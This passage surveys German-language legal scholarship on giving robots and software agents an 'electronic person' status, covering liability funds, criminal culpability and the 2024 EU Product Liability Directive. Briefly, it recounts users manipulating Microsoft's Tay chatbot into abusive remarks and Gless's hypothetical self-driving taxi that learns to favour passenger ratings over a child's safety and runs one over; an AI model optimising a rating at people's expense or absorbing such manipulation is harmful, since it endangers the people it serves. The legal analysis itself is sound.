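The private lawyer and legal theorist Marietta Auer raises this question against Teubner, who wants partial legal capacity for software agents. On Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law, he describes them as flows of information to which society ascribes identity and action. He had also argued that anyone who thinks delegating decisions to algorithms violates dignity should ban the practice openly and not pretend that no delegation has taken place. Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, answers that human dignity belongs only to human beings. In her view, dignity gives no reason for a ban,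 because only human beings make autonomous decisions in the legal sense.

Auer's claim differs from Scholz's. A GmbH also has no dignity but is still a legal subject, so one can accept both Auer's claim and Beck's conclusion. Auer opposes the new status on other grounds.

Auer first objects to the step from social theory to law. She argues that programs do not become actors just because a theory models them that way, and that even a genuine communicating collective need not be a legal person. Otherwise ecosystems would qualify too, and she remarks that she would personally prefer legal capacity for forests, ponds and mudflats.

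Auer also rejects the idea of a threshold at which software becomes autonomous. Teubner places it where a program decides under uncertainty, but Auer thinks this describes only a technical risk, like those in construction planning and road traffic. In her view, autonomy in private law is the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly by legal means, such as binding contracts, and a machine does not acquire it by becoming steadily more intelligent. This objection counts against the lists Beck used in 2010. It applies less to the posited status, because the legislature could name the classes of machine it wants to cover, though it would still need a reason to include some classes and not others.

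Auer's third objection, which concerns incentives, is to Teubner's comparison of software that concludes contracts to a human representative. She finds the comparison circular. A representative makes his own declaration and knows he is doing so. Software lacks this awareness, and Teubner supplies it by appealing to the very analogy that depends on it. Moreover, the rules on representatives exist largely to deter people from exceeding their authority. A program does not fear losing its capital, so it would be simpler to program it to stay within its authority from the start.

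Beck could reply that her fund exists to compensate victims and does not need to deter the robot. But then any deterrence has to work on the people behind the robot, and a programmer who pays the same contribution however carefully he works has little incentive to be careful.

According to Auer, the law can also deal with collective responsibility without a new status. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and being liable does not give anyone legal capacity. Courts or legislators could add up individual contributions, hold a principal responsible for subordinates, or place the burden of proof on the party whose sphere the harm came from. She agrees with Teubner that increasingly objective standards of care already reduce the problem, and that machines need no special strict liability for now. She reasons that the technology's course is still too uncertain,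 whereas he thinks the risk of autonomous decisions differs in kind from the risks that existing strict liability covers. She calls his insistence on personifying software refreshingly anachronistic at a time when big data is dissolving individuality.

Auer's remarks on chance concern the purpose of Beck's fund. Teubner would make operators liable for their software as they are for human assistants who perform a contract for them, because otherwise the customer bears the loss whenever the operator has done nothing wrong. Auer finds nothing scandalous in that, since damages are the exception in private law and most accidental losses stay with the person who suffers them. In her view, the involvement of software does not in itself mean that anyone should pay.

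For a true accident this is a fair challenge, though German law already makes exceptions for cars and pet dogs. In many of Beck's cases, however, someone in the chain may well have been careless, but the victim cannot show who. Auer expects the law to respond to growing complexity with more objective rules on attribution and the burden of proof. If such a rule required the manufacturer to show that the robot's programming was sound, an injured pedestrian could recover damages from a manufacturer that failed to do so, and the law could still treat the robot as a thing.

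## Did German-language scholars find the electronic person useful?

Some German-language scholars found the electronic person useful, but few of them took the idea from Beck. Forster and Rieder borrow from her most clearly, in a 2021 article. They cite the book chapter that grew out of her lecture when they discuss the liability fund, a new category tailored to robots, and the absurd results of making robots the full equals of human beings. Other private-law scholars mostly argue about the e-Person in general and don't mention Beck. Several criminal-law scholars cite her, but more for the questions she raised than for her design.

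Forster and Rieder start with contracts. In high-frequency trading, an algorithm already decides when to place an order and how large to make it, yet the Civil Code recognises only declarations that can be traced to a human being. An autonomous program that composes its own offer is not a messenger, because nobody gave it an offer to deliver. It is also hard to treat as a representative, because a program that determines its own conduct has no clear limits to its authority. If the program were a legal subject, the declaration would be its own, and it would acquire the claims and debts under the contract. Forster and Rieder admit that this would raise further complicated questions.

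They explain that, for accidents, the comparison with dogs fails under present law because German courts have long refused to extend strict liability by analogy. A robot's keeper is therefore not liable in the way a dog's keeper is unless the legislature says so.

### A place in the Civil Code

Forster and Rieder compare four ways of adding robots to the Code. The legislature could give a robot only the capacity to make contracts, but the Code grants that capacity only to those who can already hold rights and duties. It could give the robot full legal capacity, but would then have to decide whether a robot may marry or inherit, and whether it needs protection from pain when it has no biological body. It could also create an "e-GmbH", a company with a fund that is liable for the robot's accidents. Forster and Rieder reject the e-GmbH as an artificial detour that adds the problems of company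 law to those of robots.

Forster and Rieder prefer a third category of legal subject beside natural and juristic persons. Like Beck, they see an advantage in not having to reinterpret or stretch the two existing categories. The robot would have only the rights and duties that its dealings require, perhaps including the capacity to make contracts. Where no human being is liable, the robot would be, and the money would come from compulsory insurance or from a fund that the producer and operator pay into. Forster and Rieder conclude that the legislature could create such a status within limits. They warn, however, that this would have considerable consequences for the ideal of the human being on which the legal system rests, and that the electronic person would not solve every problem.

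### Software that decides and an operator who pays

Gunther Teubner's work, which Forster and Rieder cite, also includes the idea that a robot's capacity should extend only as far as its function requires. His *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2019) does not mention Beck, and his reasons differ from hers. Beck's typical victim cannot prove who made the mistake, while Teubner is mainly concerned with cases in which everyone involved behaved correctly and the software still made a wrong decision.

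He considers software autonomous in law when it chooses between alternatives, weighs several criteria in doing so, and its programmer can neither explain the choice afterwards nor predict the next one. He would make operators liable for such software as they are for human assistants, mainly for the sake of equal treatment. Under section 278 of the Civil Code, a business is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform a contract, even if it chose and supervised them carefully.

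Outside contracts, too, he would make the operator liable for the program's wrongful decisions. He thinks ordinary strict liability is the wrong model because it covers the dangers of a lawful activity and applies whether or not anyone acted wrongfully. It also usually excludes purely financial loss. If a program damages someone's reputation, a court must weigh the interests on both sides to determine whether the decision was wrongful.

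Teubner's software agent therefore needs no money of its own, because the operator pays. This avoids the danger of an empty fund but gives up Beck's idea of spreading the cost among the programmer, manufacturer, seller and user.

Teubner offers a different answer to the problem that troubled Beck most, that of contributions nobody can disentangle. Where people and programs work closely together, he considers treating the whole association as the holder of rights and duties. Where many programs interact, he thinks personification fails because nobody can say which program acted. The law would then have to place everyone involved in a compulsory risk pool. This pool is similar to Beck's fund but does not require any machine to become a legal person.

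### Kleiner's blueprint

Kleiner's Freiburg dissertation, *Die elektronische Person* (2021), offers the most detailed design. He argues that present law cannot fully deal with the declarations and actions of autonomous systems, and he proposes a new kind of juristic person to which the law can attribute them. This puts the e-Person in an existing category, whereas Forster and Rieder want a third one. By "autonomous system" he means the software that makes the decisions, whether or not it controls a robot. He justifies the status as a way to make such systems usable in legal dealings, and would limit it to that purpose. His introduction does not mention Beck, so the similarities do not show that he followed her.

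Kleiner takes up many matters that Beck's slides leave open. He gives the e-Person a representative, as a company has, and discusses who is liable for a system not yet registered. For the fund, he considers contributions by whoever registers the system, a guarantee from a human, a duty to top it up, and compulsory insurance for dangerous systems. He also deals with taxes, possession, copyright and winding up, and with the fact that an owner can sell an e-Person that itself takes part in legal dealings.

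The length of that list weakens Forster and Rieder's argument against the e-GmbH, which is that company law would make matters more complex. A new category needs rules on most of the same subjects, and company law already has them.

### Would ordinary liability do?

In *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (Forschung & Lehre, 2020), the Viennese private-law scholar Christiane Wendehorst rejects the electronic person. She objects on ethical grounds to treating machines like people, and she also has two practical objections. First, a liable machine would need its own assets, in which case a new form of company would be the more natural choice. Second, strict liability and compulsory insurance would produce the desired results with much less effort.

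Wendehorst's best example is cars. A car's keeper is liable for accidents even when not at fault, so self-driving cars leave no gap in liability. The pedestrian in Beck's case of the white lorry could claim against the keeper and the keeper's insurer even if nobody found out why the sensors failed. Wendehorst thinks the real question is whether keepers should go on paying the premiums once manufacturers cause most of the accidents.

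Her second example is a robot lawnmower that runs over a child's foot. No such strict liability applies here, but she argues that people may not use dangerous, unpredictable machines near children's feet, so someone will usually be liable. This is convincing for a garden but less so for a delivery robot, because once the authorities allow it on the pavement, merely using it there is not negligent. Wendehorst accepts that gaps may arise when connected devices make the cause of damage hard to find, which is close to Beck's starting point. The best reply to her is that insurance presupposes someone who is liable, and that Beck's fund spares the legislature from choosing one participant to hold liable. But the legislature made the car keeper liable long ago, and it could do the same with the robot's operator.

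Wendehorst and Teubner reach different conclusions, but both want the law to treat mistakes by software like mistakes by employees. Suppose a bank's software makes a mistake when checking a customer's credit. On the prevailing view, the bank is not liable if it bought the program from a recognised company and used and monitored it according to the instructions, though it would be liable for an employee's mistake. Teubner believes that software must have some legal capacity before it can count as an assistant. Wendehorst would apply the rules on assistants by analogy and still treat the software as a thing. Her approach is simpler, and analogy is meant for cases that a rule does not literally cover.

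Forster and Rieder report two further difficulties raised by Martin Ebers, another private-law scholar. Some AI cannot be located, and a register would not easily change that. If a program runs in many copies on servers in several countries, for example, it is unclear which copy is the person. The legislature could restrict the status to registered systems and make the operators of all others personally liable. This would work for delivery robots, but people who want to avoid liability would have little reason to register.

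Ebers also points out that a fund does not reliably protect victims against insolvency. In the hypothetical delivery robot case, two accidents emptied it. A duty to top up the fund would help as long as the participants are solvent. Compulsory insurance would help more, but insurance good enough to protect the victim can just as well cover the operator.

Practitioners have been sceptical too. Ganseforth (2021), in *Brauchen wir eine ePerson im deutschen Recht?*, lists closing liability gaps as an argument for the e-Person, but fears that the e-Person would relieve operators of liability. Beck's proposal allows recourse against participants, but this meets the objection only where someone can prove the participants' error. Ganseforth concludes that traditional legal tools are adequate and that further debate depends on the technology.

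### The Parliament, the open letter and Hilgendorf

The European Parliament made the e-Person widely known in February 2017, when it asked the Commission in a resolution on robotics to consider several options, including making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Forster and Rieder overstate this request when they describe it as a call to create the status. Beck had used the term years earlier, but that alone does not show that the Parliament got it from her. In October 2020 the Parliament instead wanted the law to clarify that AI systems have no legal personality.

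In spring 2018 a group of experts attacked the idea in an open letter to the Commission. They denied that liability for such damage would be impossible to prove. They also argued that no existing model fits, because machines cannot have human rights, a company needs people who direct and represent it, and a trust would be too complex and would not solve the liability problem.

The Würzburg criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, who had edited the volume containing Beck's chapter on status, thought the letter was mistaken. In *Digitalisierung und Recht. Bremst das Recht Innovation aus?*, Hilgendorf (2018) objects that the critics misjudge the liability problem, underestimate what a legislature can create, and overstate the importance of the status. He still prefers extending strict liability, an option he marks as "better" in his summary.

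His test case shows a limit of that preference. In 2016 users manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, into making racist and misogynist remarks. Hilgendorf imagines that Tay insults someone, who goes into shock and ends up in hospital. Extending product liability to such software would shift the burden to the manufacturer, but he notes that Tay had no defect, since it learned from its users as its makers had designed it to.

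### Paying damages and deserving punishment

An e-Person could pay damages and still be unfit for punishment. Damages shift a loss from the victim to someone else, and the money helps an injured cyclist equally whether it comes from a careless programmer, a blameless insurer or a fund. Punishment assigns blame for a wrong, so it has to fall on the wrongdoer and cannot be passed to an insurer as damages can.

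Gless (2017), in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person*, recalls that Beck asked years earlier under what conditions a robot could commit a crime or be the victim of one. Gless thinks private law and criminal law may well diverge. Private law can focus on the standard of liability, the available assets and good incentives for everyone from producer to user. Criminal law would require a general ability to recognise what is forbidden, based on ethical self-reflection.

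Gless imagines a self-driving taxi that has often received bad ratings from passengers in a hurry. No child has run in front of it in six months, so it learns to prioritise speed over watching a child at the roadside, and then it runs one over. The taxi can learn from experience, but it cannot question how much weight it should give to good ratings. One could retrain it or take it off the road, but Gless considers these protective measures rather than punishment, because an offender must understand that he is being made to suffer for doing wrong.

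She also prints a draft rule that her colleague Kurt Seelmann wrote as a joke. The penalty for an e-Person would be a lifelong electronic pillory or, in milder cases, loss of power for up to a week.

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, reach the same result by comparing robots with companies. German law makes companies pay damages but does not subject them to criminal punishment. The usual reasons are that a company cannot act and cannot recognise that its conduct is wrong. Gless, Silverman and Weigend find that the second reason also rules out punishing the robots of their time. A robot does not know that it owns anything, so its owner or a fund would in effect pay the fine. If the money came from Beck's fund, the fine would leave less for the robot's victims.

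Other criminal lawyers are less certain that robots will stay beyond blame. In *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2018), who also cite Beck, argue that society constructs culpability, though not at random. A robot could be guilty if people came to regard robots as fit to bear responsibility. That may describe how attitudes could change, but someone injured by a robot should not have to wait for them to do so.

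Gless and colleagues take up the dilemma of foreseeability that Beck left open when they discuss the liability of the people behind the machine. They reject the excuse that the robot acted on its own, just as a zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are unpredictable. But they also fear that full liability for everything a learning robot might do would drive useful robots off the market. They would therefore acquit producers who test their robots thoroughly, monitor how they learn and react at once to reports of harm. Anyone still injured would be the victim of a risk that society accepts, which makes compensation outside criminal law all the more important.

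### Product liability from 9 December 2026

New legislation closes much of the gap in compensation without making the machine a person. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces the rules that Beck found ill suited to learning machines. The Bundestag passed the German implementing act in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that from 9 December the act covers apps, software and AI systems, and that consumers can claim for lost data. The old act still applies to products marketed up to 8 December, as BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) explains, so both regimes will apply in parallel for years.

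The directive deals with Beck's difficulties as follows:

| Difficulty | Rule under the directive |
|---|---|
| The "robot" is only software | Software counts as a product |
| The machine went on learning after its sale | Courts consider the effect of its ability to learn when they decide whether it is defective |
| Only the manufacturer has the data | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses |
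| The technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link | The court presumes what is missing if the victim shows that it is likely |
| The machine was as safe as people could expect | The manufacturer is not liable |
| The loss is purely financial | The directive does not cover it |

If a delivery robot drives into someone standing on the pavement, the victim no longer has to explain what went wrong inside the robot. The court presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, and the manufacturer must then rebut the presumption. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. That would also help Hilgendorf's hospital patient, who could argue that a chatbot is defective if strangers can easily teach it to abuse people. The directive also abolishes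 the ceiling on liability for personal injury, which in Germany was 85 million euros for a single product or a series with the same defect.

Victims still have to show that a defect is at least likely. The manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology, unless national law limits this defence. The directive does not make a robot's operator liable merely for using it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault where AI causes harm. Contract and general tort law still govern financial loss caused by a trading program, one of the cases that interest Teubner.

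The directive even allows something like Beck's fund. Member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who get nothing because no one is liable under its rules or those who are liable have become insolvent. Manufacturers could pay into such a scheme in advance, and the robot would not have to own it.
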